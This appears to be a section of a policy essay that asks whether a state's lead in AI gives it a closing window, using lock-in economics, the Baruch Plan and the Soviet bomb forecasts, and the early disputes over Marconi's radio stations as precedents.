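Suppose half the buyers prefer system A and half prefer system B, in each case by 5 units, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a system's value. Buyers who prefer B will choose it until A is more than 50 adopters ahead. After that, A's larger following outweighs their preference, so every new buyer chooses A. If the two kinds of buyer are equally likely to arrive, one system must eventually win in this way, according to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, and the chance order in which buyers arrive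 determines which one. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur's first version of the work, stressed that such accidents do not always average out.

From a level start, A wins half the time. A government that wants A to win can raise that to about three times in four by first placing A with 25 extra users, paying each of them slightly over 5 units at most to overcome a preference for B. If its rival waits until A is 200 adopters ahead, the rival must offer each newcomer more than 15 units if that person prefers B, and more than 25 if the person prefers A. This is a window in the strict sense, because the same customer costs several times as much later. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make it worse. If ministries abroad believed American AI would become the standard,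 some would buy it for that reason alone.

Economists disagree about how often this happens. The usual examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, which IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published Arthur's first version, describes as inferior products that won. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the keyboard evidence and found it weak. Much of the case for the rival Dvorak layout came from its inventor, and a later government study found no advantage in retraining typists. VHS tapes played for longer than its rival's. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that people seldom stay stuck with a product when they know of a better one and switching would be worthwhile, because the better product's owner can profit by organising the switch, for instance by subsidising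 its first users.

Paul David, the economic historian who had made QWERTY famous in 1985, replied that path dependence means only that history decides the outcome, whether or not it is bad. His reply is largely right for competition between states. Washington would be satisfied if the world adopted an American system when a Chinese one would have done equally well, and lock-in can bring that about without the inefficiency that Liebowitz and Margolis doubt. A leader's protection is still limited, as their objection implies. If A were 200 adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer A would choose a new version of B that was 30 units better for everybody. AI models have lately improved fast enough to make such a jump plausible, and the Chinese government can afford to pay for a switch.

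The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start." Its modern examples are Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista, but Facebook and Google both started later than the rivals they beat.

Lock-in is more likely with software written for one company's chips than with AI models. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, uses railway gauge as its example. A gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more of the lines it connects with adopt it. Chip software is similar, since programmers, tools and later programs all depend on it. Models are easier to replace. Perplexity could offer its customers a Chinese model alongside American ones without rebuilding its business, so a country that exported only models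 would probably lock in very little.

### One standard, two preferences

Lock-in can happen without bargaining. But governments and companies often choose a common standard deliberately, and they may all want one but disagree about which. Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that many international disputes about communications, such as those over radio frequencies, have this form. In the table, each pair of numbers lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

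| | Follower adopts A | Follower adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader adopts A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Leader adopts B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both states do better with a shared standard than with two separate ones, but the leader gains more from standard A and the follower from standard B. Once they have settled on either standard, neither state gains by switching on its own. The agreement therefore needs no outside enforcement, and the commitment problem does not arise as long as the payoffs stay the same. Krasner argues that power determines which standard they settle on, since the payoffs do not.

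He describes three ways to use it. A powerful state may be able to move first. If the leader has already built its systems around A, the follower gets a payoff of 2 for joining and 1 for staying out, so it joins. A powerful state can also decide who takes part, for example by settling the matter with friendly states before others join. Or it can change the payoffs, say by selling chips only to countries that adopt A.

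This power can run out. Suppose the follower's home market grows until it earns 2.5 by using B alone while the leader uses A. The follower now prefers B whatever the leader does. The leader can keep A for a payoff of 1 or join B for 2, so it joins. An earlier agreement on A might not hold, because the follower would now gain by leaving it. An early agreement on a standard lasts only while the weaker party needs the stronger one's market, unless lock-in has made it too hard to leave by then. New generations of a technology can also reopen the choice, as happened with mobile phones.

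### Choosing before anyone knows

All of this assumes that the leader knows what it wants, and the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites, is a reason to doubt that. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), giving the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

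The dilemma means that the earliest moment is not always the best one, even when a window is closing. Suppose the chance that a government picks the right terms rises steadily from 20 to 90 per cent over some years, while its chance of obtaining whatever terms it picks falls steadily from 90 to 20 per cent. Its chance of getting the right terms is then 18 per cent at the start and at the end, but about 30 per cent halfway through. These figures are invented, and the best moment would come sooner if the government lost power faster. But a state that is tempted to hurry because its power is fading still has to weigh what it would learn by waiting.

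Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is sensible for a regulator but awkward for a state that wants to use a temporary advantage, because a stronger rival could easily revise the terms too. States could partly address this by fixing procedures and leaving the content open. For example, two governments could agree now to inspect each other's largest data centres and decide later what the inspectors should look for.

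### Whether states act on windows

If these arguments are right, history should contain many states that attacked while they were still ahead, and Stephen Van Evera thinks it does. In *Causes of War* (1999), he argues that a state that expects to lose relative power is tempted to attack early, take more risks in diplomacy, hurry negotiations and distrust agreements. He tests the theory on Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54.

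Japan in 1941 fits this pattern best. Its naval planners believed they could beat the United States if their fleet was at least half the size of the American one. They expected it to be 70 per cent as large in late 1941, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. In July 1941 the United States also cut off Japan's oil, which would leave the navy helpless within two years. Japan's leaders then argued openly that they had to fight soon or never. When some ministers wanted more analysis, the army's chief of staff said they could not spare four or five days for it. The top policy group apparently never seriously studied whether Japan could win.

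Germany is a harder test, since Hitler's ideology could also explain his attacks. That ideology called for expansion east, towards the Soviet Union, yet in 1940 he attacked France and the Low Countries first, telling his generals that time was on the enemy's side. Van Evera takes this as evidence that windows sometimes shape a war more than ideology does.

These cases show that leaders who choose war often talk about windows. They provide much less evidence of how often a window leads to war, and Van Evera did not try to find out, because he would have had to measure windows across all of history. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) asked directly whether states take advantage of such windows. Van Evera counts Lebow among the writers who are somewhat sceptical of the danger, although an earlier book by Lebow found that fear of decline drove several governments to start international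 crises.

Sceptics can point to states that had a military advantage and did not use it. In 1905 Russia was losing a war to Japan and had a revolution at home, so Germany could have fought France with little to fear in the east, but it did not. In 1933 Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany, but neither government considered a preventive war, partly because both badly underestimated Hitler's aims.

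The American case is the most useful for AI. Between 1950 and 1954 the United States more than tripled its military spending and gained a large but temporary superiority over the Soviet Union. American policy became noticeably tougher from Berlin to Indochina, and in 1953 President Eisenhower briefly considered starting a war at the best moment, as some Americans had urged in the 1940s. Van Evera gives several reasons why he did not. A war would have been costly, the allies would have objected, and Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death. Above all, America expected its superiority to fade into equality, which it could accept. This suggests testing today's claims about AI by asking whether a state expects to end up level with its rival or at its rival's mercy, since it has much less reason to hurry in the first case.

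Van Evera also thinks leaders imagine windows far more often than they have them. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 both went to war to avoid decline and brought on something much worse. Some attacks of this kind succeeded, including Japan's on Russia in 1904 and Israel's on Egypt in 1967, but Van Evera counts more disasters.

Believing that it has a limited window can endanger a state even if it does not act on the belief, because rivals notice and respond. Russia mobilised quickly in 1914 partly because its generals knew that Germany was tempted to fight before Russia finished rearming. The American oil embargo was meant to restrain Japan but gave it a deadline. Chip controls exert less pressure than an oil embargo, because ships can still move without AI chips and China makes some chips of its own, but they too could persuade a government that its position will only get worse.

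This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to lock in a lead. On Anthropic's account, the United States is currently the declining state, but tighter controls would make China the declining state instead. If Beijing believed that, it would have a reason to act before the gap widened. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state builds it. Fearon's remedy is for the rising side, which would be Washington under tighter controls, to limit its own new strength. Amodei's plan for a slowdown that preserves the American lead would only partly do this, because it would delay the growth in American power that Beijing fears without ruling it out.

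## The American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

In August 1945 the United States had a larger lead in atomic weapons than it has in AI today, because no other country had an atomic bomb. Within a year it conditionally offered to give up that lead, which goes further than the self-restraint Fearon has in mind. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, looked to these years for lessons about AI because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly, which rarely happens. The case is also a good test of the idea of a leader's window, because the monopoly ended on a known day and later chances could have come in the more than 75 years since.

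### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Major General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In April 1945 he wrote that the United States' future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). He forecast that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build its own bomb (Houghton, 2014, *(W)Archives*).

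Groves had asked the companies that built his plants how long the Soviet Union would need to copy them. On 1 June 1945 their executives gave estimates to the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to copy it, even if they started with the plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought a plant for separating uranium with magnets would take them at least three years, if captured Germans helped. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a plant that separated uranium by diffusion. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the committee concluded that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities.

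The Soviet Union needed only one of these routes to work. Its first bomb used plutonium and exploded four years and three months after Carpenter spoke, so DuPont's estimate was nearly right, while Groves's was almost five times the actual time.

The leading scientists also expected a short monopoly. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime research, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. But secrecy rules stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, and Groves could win arguments by pointing out what his opponents did not know. In early 1946 President Truman believed the monopoly would be long, a belief Zaidi and Dafoe trace directly to Groves.

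American intelligence analysts gave dates in between. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) and a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test (Burr, ed., 2009) set out what the analysts predicted and when.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected Soviet bomb | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Possible within four years | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| 1945 | Groves | After about 20 years | Houghton |
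| October 1946 | US intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
| December 1947 | US intelligence | Almost certainly not before 1951, probably not before 1953 | Steury |
| June 1948 | Groves | At least ten years after the war, even with American blueprints | Houghton |
| July 1948 | US intelligence | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | Steury |
| 20 September 1949 | US intelligence | Mid-1953 most likely | Burr |

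The Soviet test took place in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, three weeks before the last of these forecasts. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris from it, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The CIA analysts who repeated the 1953 date in the meantime had little contact with the scientists studying the debris.

Much of the error came from assumptions about uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, and a joint trust with Britain took control of sources elsewhere. Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent. Steury shows that analysts treated the shortage of good ore as a limit on Soviet progress even when good evidence contradicted it. In January 1947 the analysts learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping out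 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made three to five tons a year, and the only plausible use for that much was refining uranium. The shipments were enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts reasoned that the Soviets did not have enough ore for such a large programme, and did not change their predicted dates for a Soviet bomb.

In March 1948 they also assumed that Western export restrictions were leaving Soviet atomic plants short of equipment. In fact the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals, and according to Burr, espionage had saved them a year or two.

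### Ownership in place of inspection

Washington sought terms known as international control, under which a world body would regulate atomic weapons and the materials and science behind them. Truman committed the United States to the principle in late 1945, and that December Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission to study it.

A ban would have been hard to enforce. Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that inspectors would have to "nose into everyone's business throughout the world". He thought a ban could hold only if the United States was ready to immediately attack any country that refused inspectors, and he doubted that Americans would ever agree to that. He added that peaceful and military work were inseparable, because the difficult step was making the material, and power stations and bombs would use the same material.

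In March 1946 a State Department group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, proposed a way round this. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, did most of the drafting. The Acheson–Lilienthal report accepted that inspection alone would fail. If states may refine uranium for power stations, an inspector who finds a refinery still has to work out what it is for, whereas under a ban on all refining by states, the refinery itself would be proof of a violation.

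The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own every uranium mine in the world and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. It would also research both weapons and power. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", or mixed with another form of the element so that it would not explode. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the scheme collapsed, no state would be left with all of them.

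Parts of the report's proposal were weak. Denaturing does not work reliably, as Groves and other critics pointed out within weeks. The report did not specify what would happen to the existing bombs. It proposed that the United States hand over its information, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last, but set no deadline for it to stop making more bombs.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. The plan he took to the United Nations in June 1946 kept the authority but left mining and refining to private companies, and it made two changes that mattered more. Violators would face certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources,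 before the United States had revealed anything comparable.

The first of these changes probably achieved little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it had cast a veto. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto provision was essential, which made it hard for him to give it up in negotiations. The second change gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden veto, because it could learn what the Soviets had and then halt the plan, having given up almost nothing.

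### Who would go first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees would oversee the exchange of scientific information and compliance with the treaty, and both would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

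Each plan required the other side to give up its main protection before it could be sure of getting anything in return. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the Soviet case to the president in July. He wrote that Moscow's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientists' progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. A survey would also reveal targets for American bombers. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to keep making bombs for most of the process.

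The American fear was just as reasonable. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, while the Soviet army remained the strongest force in Europe and no inspector had the power to find a secret Soviet project. Even talking carried some risk, because the Soviets might discover how few bombs the United States had. One American war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

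Dividing the process into stages did not remove the difficulty, since one side had to take each step first and whoever held the bombs until the end could refuse to take the last step. This is the commitment problem, because neither side could make a believable promise to follow through. Zaidi and Dafoe also stress a conflict between transparency and security, and find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow to threaten its survival. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention amounted to a rejection, since no scheme could work without the Soviets.

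### Would a better offer have succeeded?

Baruch's changes may have wasted a real chance at agreement. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Boudreaux and colleagues blame the plan's failure on its unfairness. They think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will reject any AI agreement that tries to do the same.

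Zaidi and Dafoe think that better drafting would have changed little. From August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors under any scheme. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. The original Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Baruch's critics preferred, also required inspections and would have had the United States give up its bombs last.

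American support for cooperation was also weak. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought that the country could not keep it for long. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 reduced support further. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army after most American soldiers had gone home. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise, because they expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades. The long forecasts hurt the chances of an agreement, since a government that expects to be ahead for 20 years has little reason to make large concessions for a treaty.

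Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and Gromyko's recollection is a single remark made long afterwards. Still, the evidence of Stalin's intentions is consistent. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in remote circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. Such equality would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

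That last possibility is awkward for Anthropic, which expects talks with Beijing to achieve most while the United States is far ahead. In 1946 the American lead was total, and it made agreement harder. The Soviets would not accept terms that left them permanently behind, and the Americans saw no need to offer better ones. The lead also brought little influence in other negotiations. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first took a hard line and hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible. He turned to international control after finding that it did not. Anthropic could correctly reply that Stalin was unusually stubborn and that a monopoly resting on seven bombs was weaker than it looked, but this shows only that a lead might have brought leverage in other circumstances.

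### Force as the alternative

If the Soviet Union would not agree to forgo the bomb, the United States could in theory have prevented it from getting one. Several senior generals, including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before it was too late. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, wrote in 1947 that the time before any rival could attack America with weapons of mass destruction was "our years of opportunity". In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants if Moscow did not accept the Baruch Plan.

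The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, made the argument most clearly in a speech that a member of the audience later described. According to this account, he said that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, and that a war between the two powers would then follow sooner or later and be far worse than either world war. The only way to avoid it, he argued, was to attack first. His argument depends on the prediction that war would follow, which has so far been wrong.

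Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Washington did not act. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with too few planes and crews ready to deliver them. It did not know where many Soviet plants were. A strike would probably have led to a general war. Millions would have died in such a war, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought diplomacy and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion.

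Overconfidence also helped keep the peace, because officials who thought the Soviets were many years from a bomb saw no need to decide. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that credible evidence of rapid Soviet progress could have made war more likely. American public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviets already had the bomb. A correct forecast might therefore have led Washington either to make a more generous offer or to attack.

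### Later chances

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but the United States remained far ahead. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States used the interval to build up its forces and develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

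The United States and the Soviet Union began to reach agreements only once both had nuclear weapons. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, and in 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened with both countries as members. It is much weaker than the agency Acheson and Lilienthal had in mind. It owns no mines and has no authority over the great powers' arsenals. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

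Talks on ending nuclear tests started in 1958 but had produced no treaty by October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following July, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks on a partial ban, which forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can collect, as the Americans had in 1949, so each side could check most of the treaty from outside, without admitting the foreign inspectors they had argued over in 1946.

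The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed, opening for signature in 1968 and coming into force in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb by the start of 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted IAEA inspections and got help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. That is plausible, though specific fears also helped, especially Soviet worry about a West German bomb and American alarm at China's.

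In 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year and published common export rules in 1978. They could set these terms because they jointly controlled supply, nearly thirty years after the American monopoly ended. In a 1987 treaty, Moscow even agreed to let American inspectors visit its missile bases, which Stalin would never have allowed.

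These terms have lasted better than seemed likely in 1946. The parties made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, and almost every country belongs to it. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Whether a window closed in 1949 depends on the terms in question. After August 1949 the United States could no longer prevent the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Before then it might have done so by war, which would have been terribly destructive and might well have failed, but there is little sign that it could have done so by agreement. Limits on testing and on the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries became possible later, when each side had something to trade and neither had to disarm first. Waiting for them was dangerous, as the Cuban missile crisis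 showed, and the later treaties left both countries with the arsenals that the Baruch Plan was meant to prevent.

There was also a shorter window of political attention, of the kind Amodei describes. Hatz concludes from several studies that a transformative technology can briefly make very ambitious proposals respectable. Less than a year after Hiroshima, official American policy was that a world authority should own or manage all atomic work that could endanger world security. That idea never again came so close to being adopted, although the shock of the Cuban missile crisis revived interest in more modest agreements.

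### How much carries over to AI

Hatz found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts for thinking about dangerous rivalries, helps people avoid schemes that have failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. That is fair, but a claim about a window requires the two cases to be more alike, because it depends on how quickly an advantage disappears and what the state holding it can obtain in the meantime.

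Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, since few companies can make them and states can restrict their sale. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024) see limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and releasing a trained model's parameters has no direct nuclear parallel. Analysts could make a mistake similar to the one over Bitterfeld if they judge China's progress by its supply of the best chips and miss what its engineers do with poorer ones, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. The error should come to light sooner in AI, however, because Chinese companies release models that anyone can test.

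AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Groves was right that blueprints alone do not produce a bomb, and every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium. A copied AI model works as soon as its new owner has the computers to run it. Soviet spies saved their country a year or two of work, but stealing a frontier model would save the thief the whole cost of training it. A monopoly on any particular AI ability is therefore likely to last less than four years, unless developers guard their models better than the Manhattan Project guarded its secrets.

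In 1946 the American government controlled the bombs, the plants and most of the secrets, so Truman could offer to hand them over, whereas private companies own today's leading AI models. Nuclear power was still only a hope, so an international authority would have taken little away from any country's economy. AI already earns money in many industries, and a world body that owned every large data centre would be taking over working businesses whose owners would resist. But AI's commercial value also gives the leading country something to trade. The Manhattan Project made nothing that Soviet factories wanted to buy, while many Chinese companies would like more American chips.

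AI training runs are much harder to detect from abroad than nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Apart from what it could learn through checks on chips, a government would discover a rival's new AI ability mainly when a company released the model or someone used it. Companies can also keep their best models private, so public tests may understate the leader's advantage. The 1963 test ban worked because each side could detect most violations without entering the other's territory, but few rules on AI could be enforced that way.

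The most important difference from AI may be that the value of nuclear weapons levels off. Once a country can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker, more bombs add little to its safety. The superpowers could therefore agree to limits without either fearing that the other would pull ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in AI. If there is none, each side would always have something to gain from one more advance, and states may not get the kind of later chances to agree on limits that made the failure of 1946 less serious.

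Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), whose proposal Hatz describes, think mutual vulnerability could be a substitute. Each state would refrain from bidding for AI dominance because it knew rivals could sabotage its data centres. This would only work if rivals noticed the bid in time, but American analysts missed a Soviet bomb programme that was using at least six times as much pure calcium in a month as the United States made in a year.

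## International rules for radio and mobile telephony

Amodei thinks policymakers rely too much on telecommunications as a precedent for AI. But for technical standards, it is a closer precedent than nuclear weapons. Radios and telephones have to work with other people's, so rival makers usually want a common standard, as Krasner described, and argue mostly about whose to use. In the 1900s a British company tried to make others adopt its standard by refusing to connect with anyone else. A century later most of the world used the same mobile standards. A Chinese company had prospered under them, and several governments tried to keep it out of their networks.

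### Marconi's refusal

Wireless telegraphy sent Morse code by radio, mostly between ships and the shore. The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi founded his company in London in 1897, and it was the first to make a business of the technology. Waterbury (1903), a New York banker who represented the United States at the first international talks on wireless telegraphy, described the company's position in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*. He put the practical range of ships' equipment at only 30 to 40 miles, regardless of manufacturer. Marconi had sent signals across the Atlantic, but for everyday messages the company's main advantage was its stations, which stood on both sides of the ocean and at several posts of Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

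The company tried to make this advantage last by forbidding its stations to exchange messages with ships that carried a rival's equipment. Shipowners therefore had to consider how many stations each make of equipment could reach, and Marconi's rivals could offer few. Every new Marconi station made their position worse. This is the kind of lock-in Arthur described, except that the company deliberately created much of the incompatibility. Marconi claimed that different systems could not work together, but by 1906 the US Navy had been using eight of them side by side for three years.

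Marconi also tied governments to the policy. Balbi's *How Marconi Influenced Italian Telegraphic Policy* describes a contract that gave Italy free use of Marconi's patents. In return, Italy's commercial stations would communicate only with Marconi equipment for 14 years from February 1903. When the Italian government asked for changes, Marconi refused, partly because, he said, rival systems were copies of his own. In 1905 he offered to cancel the contract. Italy declined because it would have lost the patents, and the company's managing director later admitted that the company would have been in an awkward position if Italy had accepted.

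### Two conferences in Berlin

In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a liner with German wireless equipment. According to Waterbury, operators at a Marconi station answered the ship as it approached the Isle of Wight, then refused to take a message when they learned it was using a rival's equipment. The emperor called an international conference, which met in Berlin in August 1903.

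Each side argued that it was too early for what the other wanted. Marconi's defenders said that rules would hold back a young technology, and that the company had won its lead in fair competition. Germany and France replied that nobody could yet tell which system was best, so governments should not let one company shut out the others. Critics pointed out that telegraph cable companies did not make their own cables or instruments, whereas Marconi wanted to control both the service and the equipment. Luigi Solari, an Italian delegate, proposed that the world temporarily adopt a single system, chosen for its range and organisation. Only Marconi's system met those criteria, and according to Balbi's sources, the company was already paying Solari.

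Most delegations voted to make the exchange of messages compulsory. Britain and Italy did not, though Britain suggested that Marconi's stations might accept rivals' messages for an extra charge. According to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the principles the conference drafted became the basis of later radio regulation. But the follow-up conference, planned for 1904, did not meet until October 1906. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, attributes the delay to two British requests for more time, one made jointly with France, and to the Russo-Japanese War. The delay gave Marconi's company about two more years to build stations.

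Twenty-seven countries took part in the 1906 conference. Article 3 of their convention obliged coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system either used. The convention also gave distress calls priority, capped charges, and let any member leave with a year's notice. Britain could not accept Article 3 in full without breaking its contract with Marconi. The conference therefore let governments exempt some coastal stations if they opened others in the same area that would serve everyone. Eighteen countries declared they would not use this exemption.

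The American delegates then demanded the same rule for messages between ships. According to *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), the chief British delegate told them that his side "would fight us tooth and nail". Britain later offered to accept the rule for messages about saving life and property, but the Americans would not compromise. The conference put the rule in a separate agreement so that Britain could sign the main convention without accepting it. Twenty-one countries signed the separate agreement, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not. The next year, British representatives told colonial leaders that they had obtained every point they wanted despite a hostile majority. They had obtained exceptions, but the general rule was the one Germany and the United States had proposed.

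### Britain, the United States and the *Titanic*

Many in Britain thought their government was giving away a lead. In a Commons debate in July 1907, the first speaker said that Britain owned more wireless stations than all other nations together (Hansard, 1907). He asked why it should trade away a national asset for a treaty under which it would have no more say than Persia or Uruguay. He also thought the exemption was useless. If Britain used it, foreign ships would remove their Marconi sets and Marconi would lose their business, but if Britain did not, compulsory exchange would ruin the company's organisation. A second speaker said that Marconi's monopoly rested on efficiency and that the government could always license competitors.

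The Admiralty disagreed. It had admitted that Marconi's network would be a great advantage in an emergency, but it thought rejecting the convention would be a serious mistake, and the government ratified it. Britain's interest evidently differed from that of its leading company, because a navy wants to reach as many ships as possible, whoever made their equipment.

The United States had fought hardest for the convention but took more than five years to ratify it. A former attorney general who now ran Marconi's American company led the opposition in the Senate. National Electric Signaling, an American competitor, also objected, although compulsory exchange would have opened Marconi's stations to its customers. It feared that its patents would lose value, and one of its lawyers argued that the convention's detailed rules were out of date before anyone had adopted them. The Senate shelved the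 convention in 1908.

The treaty's members changed the Senate's mind by excluding the United States, the country that had campaigned hardest against Marconi's use of exclusion. In late 1911 they withdrew its invitation to the next conference, in London, because it had not ratified the treaty. The Senate committee took up the treaty again in February 1912 and heard objections for a few hours. The full Senate approved it in April, and the members then renewed the invitation.

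The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912 with the loss of more than 1,500 lives. A ship no more than 20 miles away missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had stopped work for the night. Howeth points out that the American move towards regulation had already begun, since a Senate committee had approved the main radio bill before the sinking. The disaster had more effect on the London conference that June, where delegates added rules on continuous radio watches, emergency power and control of the airwaves around a ship in distress.

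Britain, Italy and Japan also accepted compulsory exchange between ships, as the Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy* reported on 13 June. The new Article 3, printed in HM Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), required every ship's station to exchange messages with every other. It still allowed new systems that could not communicate with existing ones, provided they had not been designed that way to exclude competitors.

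### Did the refusal create the coalition?

Marconi's policy was already failing before the *Titanic* sailed. Under pressure from the French and German governments, Italy had asked for changes to its contract, and in February 1911 Marconi let Italian coastal stations communicate with French and German ships. Balbi considers the policy essentially abandoned by then, although evidence at the *Titanic* inquiries suggested that many operators at sea still followed it. The contract with Italy should have protected the company's exclusive position until 1917, but that position ended about six years early.

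The refusal clearly led to the first conference and was its main subject, but it does not fully explain why so many countries joined Germany. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and France, Germany and the United States saw Marconi's policy as an attempt to extend that dominance to radio. France and Germany also wanted to promote their own manufacturers. They would probably have wanted common rules in any case, but they would have had much less reason to unite against a company that accepted everyone's messages. The Italian navy ministry made a similar argument to Marconi in 1903, saying that open exchange would let him demonstrate his superiority and win customers willingly.

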